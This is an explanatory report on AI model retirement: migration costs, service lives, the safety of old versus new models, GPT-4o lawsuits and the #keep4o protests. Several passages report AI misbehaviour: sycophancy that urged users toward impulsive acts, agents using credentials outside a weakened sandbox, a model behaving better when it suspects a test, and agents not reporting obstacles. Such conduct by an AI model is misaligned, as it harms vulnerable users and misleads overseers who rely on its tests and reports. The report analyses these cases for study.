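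A deadline may also work less well if the provider moves it. In March 2026 Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1. Developers made a steady 23 to 29 migration commits a week from February to July, with no rush around either date. By contrast, they made 25 times as many commits in the week after three of Anthropic's short-notice retirements as in a typical earlier week. Kim could not tell whether Google had switched the model off gradually or whether the projects depended on it less.

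The study leaves out software that nobody ever migrated. If there were 25 such programs for every 100 that moved, the share ready by the deadline would fall from 18 percent to about 14. It also excludes private company code, whose developers may be better prepared than hobbyists. The 82 percent figure therefore describes public projects that someone eventually updated, which may not be typical of the software used in hospitals, banks or government offices.

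### Why a better model can break a working program

If a new model puts its answer in a different order or adds a polite sentence, a person can usually cope, but a program that expects one exact format may reject the whole reply. Developers also write their prompts by trial and error, so a prompt often relies on undocumented behavior of one version.

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at Tursio, whose software turns plain-language questions into database searches. The company had written its prompts for GPT-4-32k, and they passed every test on that model. They passed 98 percent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 percent on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally and guesses less about what the user wants. Many customers would count that as an improvement, but the old prompts had relied on the guessing. For example, when someone asked how a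 figure had changed "over time", GPT-4.1 sometimes failed to sort the results by date. GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks that the rest of the software could not read.

A failure rate of 2 percent matters because one Tursio search uses 33 model calls on average. If each call had even a 1 percent chance of a serious error, independent of the others, about 28 percent of searches would contain at least one. The company was able to solve its problem with some engineering work. It rewrote its prompts with explicit rules and examples, and the new prompts passed every test on GPT-4.1.

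That work may not last long. Tursio had to leave GPT-4-32k after a year's notice, then GPT-4.5-preview after three months'. OpenAI will shut down the GPT-4.1 snapshot on January 14, 2027, and if Tursio still uses it, the company will have to move for the third time in less than two years.

Developers who compare average scores can miss this kind of damage. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. When they shuffled the results between versions, this method found almost no false changes.

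Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points. The newer model was reliably better on 17 percent of the problems but reliably worse on 6 percent. On a test of following instructions, the average rose by 1.9 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3 percent of the items. A customer whose program depends on the kinds of tasks that got worse would be worse off after the upgrade, even though the average improved.

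GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 at following instructions under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower when the scoring ignored superficial differences in formatting. Most people would hardly notice these differences, but a program that requires the exact format might stop working after switching to the newer model.

Prompts also do not transfer perfectly between models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts tuned for each of eleven models on the others, using questions about whether one statement follows from another. On average, a prompt tuned for another model lowered accuracy by 1.4 percent compared with the model's ordinary prompt. Earlier work reviewed in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) found that the best prompt templates did not transfer even between models of the same family. Most of these tests compare different models rather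 than an old version and its successor, which may behave more alike.

An old prompt sometimes works well on a new model. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* how they had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-service product from the software company Verint. They tried rewriting the prompt for one of the new models, both by hand and with automatic tools, but no version was clearly better than the original. They tested only 51 of their own questions and 200 from a public collection, but their results suggest that a company should test its old prompt before paying someone to rewrite it.

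New versions can also reject settings that old ones accepted, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the parameters that the company has removed from the latest version of its interface, and a request that includes it gets an error. A program that sets temperature would therefore still fail if its developer changed only the model's name.

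Lycoming tentatively linked valve wear to unleaded 94-octane fuel. Octane ratings are useful but don't cover everything a particular engine needs, and the same is true of average test scores for a program that relies on an AI model.

### Users with harder problems

For some users, switching models takes more than changing a few lines of code. Some of them have no substitute, some have one they are not allowed to use or cannot afford, and others could switch but have not yet.

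| User | What gets in the way | In what sense they "cannot migrate" |
|---|---|---|
| Company with a fine-tuned model | The extra training does not carry over to another model | A substitute usually exists but costs money |
| Owner of a large searchable archive | The whole archive needs processing again | A substitute exists but costs money |
| Organisation that must approve each model | Testing and approval take time | A substitute exists, but the user lacks permission |
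| Owner of a device with little memory | A newer model may not fit | No substitute for that device, or the cost of a new one |
| Researcher studying the old model | The study needs that exact version | No substitute |
| Person attached to a model's manner | Other models feel different | No substitute for the relationship, though other models can do the same work |
| Customer of a product built on the model | The customer may not know which model it uses | Often nobody has made the change yet |

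**Fine-tuned models.** Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of one base model, and the adjustments don't work in a model with different weights. The customer can reuse the training examples to train another model, but has to pay for the training and test the result. On October 23, 2026, OpenAI removed customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. In January 2024, it had shut down its first fine-tuning system and every model customers had made with it.

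OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. Existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027, and on January 14 the company will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their fine-tuned versions. In a forum thread titled *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted, and said that only GPT-4.1 models were still available for ordinary fine-tuning. If so, customers have no newer OpenAI model to retrain.

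Many of these users may no longer need fine-tuning, because newer models follow instructions better and a careful prompt may be enough. Prompting may not work for everyone, though. In another thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user said that prompts and stored reference material had failed to give a fictional character a consistent personality, while a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had succeeded. That user could still train an open-weight model or move to another provider.

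A provider can also choose to keep fine-tuned models running. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service and supports customers' fine-tuned versions after it retires the base model. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reported that hundreds of customers used fine-tuned versions of these two models. Microsoft also extended customers' ability to train new ones. OpenAI's customers are therefore constrained by a business decision as well as a technical limit.

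Many programs search document archives with an embedding model, which turns each passage of text into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, but only if the same model produced both. Anyone who changes models has to process every stored document again, or searches will return irrelevant results. OpenAI retired sixteen of its early embedding models on January 4, 2024, after six months' notice. Reprocessing a small archive might take minutes. A company with hundreds of millions of documents would need a budget and a plan, but it could keep the old system running until the new one was ready.

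**Systems that need approval.** Verint's product handles an average of 5.3 million chats a month across six world regions. The company could consider only models that had passed its internal checks for bias, privacy, licensing and cost, and could run in the regions its customers required. Eleven models qualified. Casey and colleagues then dropped two because they could not reliably produce the required output format, and others for accuracy or speed.

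Anthropic recommended Claude Haiku 4.5 as the successor to Claude 3 Haiku, and it scored best in Verint's tests of correctness. But it was available in only one of the four regions outside the United States that Verint listed. A provider's recommended replacement can therefore perform well and still be unusable for some customers. Verint instead chose an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, for most of the work, and an Amazon model for requests that involved files. It expected the new system to be cheaper, faster and at least as good.

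A hospital or government agency could face a stricter version of the same problem. It might have to repeat a clinical evaluation, update a security approval or sign a new contract before staff could use another model. As with aircraft certificates, the delay comes from a rule that protects other people, so a provider cannot dismiss it as procrastination. But the institution approved the model based on what it knew at the time, so the approval is a weak reason to keep using the model if the provider later finds it unsafe.

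**Old hardware.** A model that runs on a device has to fit into its memory. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes and one with 32 billion takes up about 16, so an industrial controller or cheap laptop with 8 gigabytes could run only the smaller one. The device's owner may have no suitable substitute until someone releases a better small model, and may be unable to afford new hardware. A provider's shutdown date does not affect a model running on the device, so the owner's difficulty matters mainly when a regulator or manufacturer asks for the model's removal.

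Researchers who study how a particular model behaves cannot replace it with a better one. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to them for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again at some point. Xu and Wu reduced their dependence by publishing every response they collected. Others can score those answers again after the models are retired, but they cannot ask the models new questions. Researchers could work with a copy that is closed to the public, so a provider does not have to keep serving everyone for their sake.

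After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users in August 2025, some of them protested until the company brought it back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the protest's hashtag. About 13 percent of the posts described depending on the model for work, 27 percent described an emotional bond, and 6 percent described both.

Some users had built the way they worked around GPT-4o and found its successor less creative. OpenAI (2026) later said that some paying customers had needed more time to move uses such as creative ideation. These users had a substitute but needed to adjust to it. Others were emotionally attached to GPT-4o itself. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote of a companion. A notice period can give these users time to prepare and say goodbye, but it cannot provide a substitute.

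The posts came from only 381 accounts, whose owners had all chosen to use a protest hashtag, so the percentages do not apply to GPT-4o's users in general. People also write differently for an audience than in private. The study is good evidence that strong attachments exist, but not of how many people have them or how long the distress lasts.

**Customers of other products.** Make, a service for connecting programs into automatic routines, warned users that any routine using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after June 15, 2026. According to Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, users had to find the affected steps and choose another model themselves. Each fix is easy for someone who reads the notice and remembers how the routine works. A small business whose routine was built by a contractor may learn of the change only when its invoices stop going out.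 Kim also found commits by developers who first learned of a retirement from an error message. Sometimes a contractor had created the account, so the provider's emails never reached the people who relied on the software.

### How long a version stays in service

AI model versions have short working lives. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) examined 141 dated text-model snapshots and found a median service life of 16 months, after accounting for versions that are still running. The median was 18 months for OpenAI, 16 for Anthropic, 11 for Mistral and 10 for Google.

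Individual versions vary widely, as the dates in their names and the providers' retirement lists show.

| Model version | Date of version | Retirement | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 months |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 months |
| claude-3-haiku-20240307 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | August 2025 | December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months |
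| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| claude-opus-4-1-20250805 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |

The average American piston aircraft is about 34 times as old as a typical model version is when it is retired. AI customers therefore have almost the opposite problem from aircraft owners, because a company that runs the same program for ten years may have to replace its model seven times. A single replacement may be easy, but the company has to repeat the testing every year or so.

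Switching models is especially hard for institutions with slow approval. Suppose a hospital takes nine months to check a new version, starting on the day of its release. If the version has a median service life, the hospital can then use it for seven months before the provider retires it. If the hospital waits for a 60-day retirement notice before checking the successor, it will have no approved model for seven months. It could avoid the gap by testing new versions as they appear or by running an open-weight model, though the latter would require it to watch for safety problems itself.

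Most customers leave an AI model well before its provider retires it. Zhang and colleagues tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. The most capable new versions lost half their share of revenue within about twelve weeks of their launch period. By the time a provider issued its final retirement notice, typically 11 months after release, the median version had 2.5 percent of its peak share.

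That figure makes the remaining use look smaller than it is, because the market was growing fast. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year, so a version with a fortieth of its peak share could still bring in roughly a quarter of its peak revenue. OpenRouter's customers can also switch unusually easily, by changing one line. Zhang and colleagues expect businesses with carefully tested systems to move more slowly, but their data do not cover those businesses.

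Providers know better than any outside researcher who still uses an old model. They can see which accounts send requests to it, how many they send, and whether they have also begun to use a newer model. A customer who already sends most requests to the newer model has probably forgotten to update a program. One who has sent every request to the same fine-tuned model for two years is more likely to need help. A provider could contact both kinds of customer before retiring the model and ask what is stopping them from switching.

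## Are old AI models more dangerous than their replacements?

Retiring a model on safety grounds protects people only if they move to something safer. Part of that comparison is easy for avgas, because unleaded fuel contains almost no lead, whatever its other faults. An AI model has no single harmful ingredient to remove, and a newer version can be safer in one respect and more dangerous in another. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users fought to keep. Its most clearly dangerous version was an update that lasted less than a week.

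### The update of April 2025

People who chose GPT-4o in ChatGPT did not always get the same version, because OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year, all under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how another update, completed on April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

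The fault came from a stage of training in which the model writes answers, the company scores them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score high. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often reward agreement, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

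OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Automated test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch checks measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The model endangered ordinary users, but the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious ones.

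By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day. Removing the new version was easy because hardly anyone had had time to depend on it.

In this case the older model was safer. A new model that passes its maker's tests may still have dangers those tests don't cover, and its popularity with users can be a sign of them.

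### What the lawsuits allege and what courts have decided

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from the people close to him, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), which calls the suit the first of its kind against the company. In November, the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleged that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, says OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market without meaningful safety testing.

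One case also concerns the death of someone other than the user. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified her son's delusions before he killed her and himself.

Lawyers for several families described a common set of design faults in a memorandum filed with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). They objected to ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, humanlike manner, flattery, tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. They said these features made users psychologically dependent, and that OpenAI neither tested the product properly nor warned people. According to the memorandum, its eight cases involve the same version of ChatGPT.

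Court decisions so far have mostly been about procedure. On February 3, 2026, a California judge grouped twelve cases so one court could manage them together, a step OpenAI supported. In April a federal judge let a separate suit over the Connecticut deaths continue alongside the state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Neither judge decided whether ChatGPT caused a death.

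The main legal dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield it from that rule. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that courts have usually treated software as a service, and that negligence and wrongful death claims will probably depend on proving causation case by case.

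The number of suits has grown quickly. Swift counted about two dozen in July (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By December 1 the coordinated group had 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Florida sued in June and eight more states in October, accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

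These suits are a serious reason to investigate GPT-4o, but they don't show whether it is more dangerous than its successors. OpenAI reported more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025. Among so many people, some would have died by suicide whichever model they used, so each case depends on what the conversations contained and what else was happening in the person's life. Suits also follow deaths by months, so an older model will have more of them even if a newer one is equally dangerous.

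The alleged harms continued after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. One suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, more than two months after the withdrawal. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts.

### A clinical comparison of three models

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts, each with ten messages from an imaginary user. Eight covered mental health, including panic attacks, grief and suicidal thoughts, and six covered companionship, including one about a lonely retiree who comes to rely on the AI. Each model went through every script five times, producing 2,100 replies in total. A language model then scored each reply from 1 to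 10 on six measures.

| Measure | Weight in total | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a crisis | 30% | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 20% | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Giving reliable information | 15% | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 |
| Empathy | 15% | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Consistency | 10% | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 |
| Keeping suitable boundaries | 10% | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |
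| Weighted total | | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The later models were better at recognizing a crisis but worse at avoiding harmful advice and giving reliable information. Those three differences were statistically significant. The differences in empathy, consistency, boundaries and total score were small enough to be due to chance.

GPT-5-mini's slightly higher total also depends on how much each measure counts. If harmful advice counted for 30 percent and recognizing a crisis for 20, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini would both score 9.20. Keeman and Keeman had good reason to weight crises most heavily, since a missed one can be fatal, but another clinician could reasonably choose different weights.

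Average scores also hide large differences between the models at critical moments. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In the script about panic attacks, GPT-4o did better, scoring 9.68 for avoiding harmful advice against GPT-5-mini's 7.64. In both scripts, all five conversations with the better model scored higher than all five with the other.

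GPT-4o was also less consistent than GPT-5-mini at recognizing a crisis. The standard deviation of its scores was 2.26, compared with 1.03 for GPT-5-mini. This matters because a good average doesn't help a person in danger whose one conversation goes badly.

Looser advice can also be fatal. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. One unproven case cannot show which generation of models gives worse medical advice, but the advice score should capture this kind of harm.

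The study has several weaknesses. Keeman and Keeman scored the replies with a tool made by the first author's company, and no human clinicians checked the scores. The simulated users followed a fixed script, so they could not react to a bad reply as a real person would. The automated judge may also have failed to measure the warmth that GPT-4o's defenders described, so similar empathy scores do not prove that they imagined the difference.

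The study did not compare the versions most ChatGPT users had, which is a bigger problem for a decision about retirement. It tested a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024, which predates both the sycophantic update and the version OpenAI restored afterwards. Its newest model was a small one, while most people who left GPT-4o in ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5, so the result is relevant but does not replace a test of GPT-5.2. The researchers also reached the models through the developer interface, so they did not test the rest of ChatGPT.

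The study is good evidence that newer OpenAI models are not safer in every way, but weaker evidence of how much people's safety improved or worsened when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

### Comparing agents

Many newer models work as agents that carry out tasks with tools such as files, websites and passwords. This creates dangers that a chatbot without these tools does not pose. The complaints in the October state lawsuits cover flattery as well as "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions.

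In one set of tests, an older model looked far more dangerous than its replacement. In November 2026 Anthropic reported how often its models went outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39 percent of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 percent, according to a summary by the news site Help Net Security.

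However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often. If it behaves well partly because it suspects a test, it may behave worse in real use. A short calculation shows how much suspicion would be necessary to explain the whole improvement. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never misbehaved when it suspected a test, and otherwise misbehaved as often as Mythos 5:

share of scenarios without suspicion = 3.1 ÷ 39 ≈ 8 percent

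Mythos 5.2 would then have had to suspect a test in about 92 percent of scenarios. That rate is high but possible for a current model, and unspoken suspicion would not appear in the count. Anthropic could check this by comparing the model's behavior in scenarios where it voiced suspicion with its behavior in the rest. Anthropic could also compare both models on records of real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

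In OpenAI's November 2026 comparison, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, that had blocked its work. A company whose staff check every result would probably be safer with the newer model, but one that relies on the agent to report its own problems might not be unless it also changes the agent's instructions. OpenAI says instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

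### How an unchanged model can become more dangerous

A snapshot's weights stay fixed, but the harm it causes also depends on who uses it and for what. A simple way to estimate that harm is:

expected harm = conversations × share in a risky situation × chance of a harmful reply × severity

Suppose a model has a million conversations a month, and 1 percent of them, or 10,000, are with people in crisis. If 90 percent of the traffic moves to a newer model but people in crisis are more likely to stay, their share of the remaining 100,000 conversations might rise to 5 percent, or 5,000. The old model's total harm would halve, but its average conversation would be five times as risky. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible for GPT-4o, since some of the people who most wanted to keep it described an emotional bond.

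The way people use a model can change too. OpenAI said in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen a year earlier, when it launched GPT-4o. Tests that seemed adequate when people mostly used a model for homework and code may be inadequate once they confide in it.

New attacks can also make a harmful reply more likely. A jailbreak is a message written to get around a model's refusals. When someone publishes a jailbreak that works on a particular snapshot, anyone can copy it. The provider can train its next model to resist the attack, but it can protect the old snapshot only from outside, for example with a filter. If the provider adapts its filters mainly to newer models, the old snapshot gradually loses that protection too.

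Some of the dangers of an old AI model can shrink when a more capable one becomes available. A criminal who wants help breaking into a computer then has little reason to use the old model, so it may contribute less to crime even though its refusals have become easier to get around. A gallon of leaded avgas, by contrast, contains the same amount of lead whatever other fuels are on sale.

### What safeguards can do

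A provider can often make a hosted model safer without changing its weights. How well this works depends on whether another program can recognize or block the danger.

| Danger | What the provider can add | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A known jailbreak | A filter that recognizes the wording | New wordings |
| A child using a service meant for adults | Age checks or software that estimates age | Wrong estimates and false answers |
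| An open statement of suicidal intent | A detector that shows a helpline or alerts a person | Indirect signs of distress |
| An agent using passwords it should not have | Narrow permissions and human approval | Misuse of access that the task requires |
| Dangerous medical advice | A block on certain subjects | Errors on other subjects, and the loss of useful answers |
| Flattery that feeds a delusion | New instructions, reminders and time limits | The model's tendency to agree, which can affect any reply |

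Limits on access are the most dependable safeguard because they work even when the model behaves badly. For example, an agent cannot misuse a password it cannot reach. But the limits have to hold in practice, and stricter ones make the agent less useful.

Filters work less well when the danger develops over the course of a conversation. In the script about the lonely retiree, GPT-4o's score for recognizing a crisis fell from 10.0 in the first reply to 4.0 in the eighth, as the user gradually became dependent, while GPT-5-mini still scored 9.87. In the script about suicidal thoughts, GPT-4o caught up only after the user had made the danger completely explicit. A filter that looks for explicit statements would therefore help least in the conversations that GPT-4o handled worst.

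A stronger safeguard could check the whole conversation and switch to a newer model when it detected a risk. The user would then lose the old model just when the conversation became most personal. Someone attached to GPT-4o might experience that as a withdrawal, but people who use it only for creative writing could keep using it.

Age estimation is a more targeted safeguard. By January 2026 OpenAI had introduced software in most countries to predict which ChatGPT users were under 18. A provider could use such a system to block minors from an old model that handles crises badly and still let adults use it. This would not protect vulnerable adults or teenagers misclassified as adults.

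OpenAI's April 2025 update is the best real test of an added safeguard here. New instructions reduced much of the harm within hours, but the company still went back to the earlier version. A safeguard can be useful as a stopgap even when it is too weak to justify keeping a model in service.

None of this works reliably for open-weight models, whose users can ignore any filters or advice that the makers publish.

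### What would justify removal

A provider that calls a model unsafe should be able to say what harm it causes, to whom and in which uses. GPT-4o's difficulty in recognizing a crisis matters a great deal to a teenager who confides in it, but hardly at all to a firm that uses it to sort invoices. In February 2026 OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT but left it available to developers. This roughly matches the difference in danger, although developers can also build companion apps. OpenAI attributed the removal to low use and improved successors, and did not cite safety.

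The provider should also test the model, with its safeguards on, against the replacement that users would get. It should repeat each test many times, as Xu and Wu did for ordinary tasks, and publish the measures on which the replacement is worse. Providers are best placed to run the same safety test on every version in a model family because they hold the old weights.

When the results conflict, the decision should depend on how people use the model. Missing fewer crises is probably worth somewhat looser advice in a companion app, but it may not be in a service that answers questions about medicines. If an affordable safeguard would lower the old model's risk to about the replacement's, the case for removing the old model is weak.

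A provider does not always need a safer replacement before retiring a model. If a model gave terrorists substantial help with a biological weapon and no safeguard could prevent this, the provider should switch the model off even if its customers had no alternative. Comparing it with a successor would help customers choose what to use next, but the provider would not need that comparison to justify removing it.

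Providers also shouldn't wait for a court to prove that a model caused harm. More than fifteen months after the Raine family sued, the parties in the California cases were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI reversed the April update after a weekend of evidence, which was reasonable because users lost little and the company could have restored the update if it had been wrong. Permanently retiring a model that people have built on for two years requires stronger evidence, but a provider can suspend the riskiest uses while it gathers that evidence.

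OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline." A provider that uses such an exception should publish the test results that justify it, leaving out details of new attacks, so that customers can tell whether the model is dangerous or has just become expensive to run.

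## What happened when AI models were withdrawn?

Some users have lost an AI model with no notice, while others have had seven months to prepare. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice and reversed the first removal within days. The US defence department spent more than half a year removing Claude, Anthropic's family of models, after a dispute over contract terms. Nearly everyone affected could use another model, so most of the arguments were about whether the replacement was good enough.

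### GPT-4o goes and comes back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from most accounts. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, the longest run of any model after the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI presented the change as an upgrade and gave users no notice period. At the time, the blogger Simon Willison relayed a concern that people who relied on the model for advice about their lives would suffer a sudden loss, even if ChatGPT was right to become more careful with such questions.

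Thousands of people posted complaints and petitions within hours of the model's withdrawal. Lai quotes a customer who had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business." Another wrote "I lost Solace today," referring to a companion by name.

Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Nairametrics (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them plenty of notice before any future retirement. People on the free plan did not get the model back, so access depended on whether users could pay rather than how much they relied on it.

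In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model partway through a conversation if the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. Users attached to the restored GPT-4o therefore began to lose it in some of their most personal conversations, months before it left ChatGPT for good.

### The second removal

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, and that newer models now had the warmth and creative skill people had missed in August.

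Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1 percent could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1 percent of the 700 million or more people who used ChatGPT each week, it would be at least 700,000. The percentage is a fair measure of how few people the removal would affect. But OpenAI had limited GPT-4o to paying customers and made other models the default, so the percentage understates how popular the model was among people who had a choice and is a poor measure of how many would have liked to keep it.

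In the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), protesters from the #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained that OpenAI had not given them the "plenty of notice" it had promised. Fifteen days' notice seems too short for someone who had built a working routine or a relationship around the model over a year or more.

Some users also disliked the replacement because of its safety features. Fortune reports complaints that talking to GPT-5.2 did not feel the same as talking to GPT-4o, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship these users had formed. A safer substitute cannot fully satisfy such users, because they want back some of the behavior the provider meant to remove.

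According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept GPT-4o longer than other users, until April 3, inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. These then moved automatically to the nearest newer model. Old conversations stayed in people's accounts, but new replies in them would come from a newer model.

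OpenAI had said that feedback about GPT-4o shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. Anyone who had settled on GPT-5.1 as the closest match to GPT-4o had to adjust again.

### A slower end for developers

Developers kept some versions of GPT-4o much longer than ChatGPT users did. OpenAI has closed access in stages.

| Who lost access | Announcement | End of access | Notice |
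|---|---|---|---|
| Most ChatGPT users | None | August 7, 2025 (reversed for paying users) | None |
| ChatGPT's paying users | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| Developers using chatgpt-4o-latest | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 91 days |
| Developers using the May 2024 snapshot | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 184 days |
| Developers using the August and November 2024 snapshots | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 (scheduled) | 92 days |

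OpenAI updated the version called chatgpt-4o-latest to follow the GPT-4o in ChatGPT. When OpenAI announced that it would withdraw this version, it regarded GPT-4o as a legacy model with relatively low use among developers, VentureBeat reported. Wu points out that OpenAI never released a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o later than November 2024. After February 2026, a ChatGPT user with the skill to move to the developer service could therefore talk to a version of GPT-4o, but not the one that had been in ChatGPT.

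The last stage is shorter than the six months that OpenAI promises for generally available models. OpenAI allows itself three months for specialised variants, but GPT-4o doesn't look like one, and the company gave no safety reason in its notice for moving faster. A developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the January shutdown came "without required notice." OpenAI offers to discuss dedicated capacity with developers who need a model after its shutdown, but a small customer may not be able to afford it.

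### What the protesters asked for

Two studies have analysed posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. Lai's study covered nine days in August 2025, and two researchers read and coded every English post. About a third of these posts (501) expressed emotional attachment, practical dependence or both.

Lai also argues that taking away people's choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. Many posts support this reading, including one that called choosing whom to talk to "a basic right." But Lai measured only which kinds of language appeared together in posts, and that can't show that the loss of choice caused the protest. People who already thought in terms of rights may simply have described the removal that way.

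Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, from August 2025 to the end of March 2026. Wu defined the categories and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts into them. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 40 percent gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Among those, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent mentioned the model's style or the quality of its replies, and 28 percent mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative. Each post could have up to two reasons.

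Just under half of the classified posts made a specific demand.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
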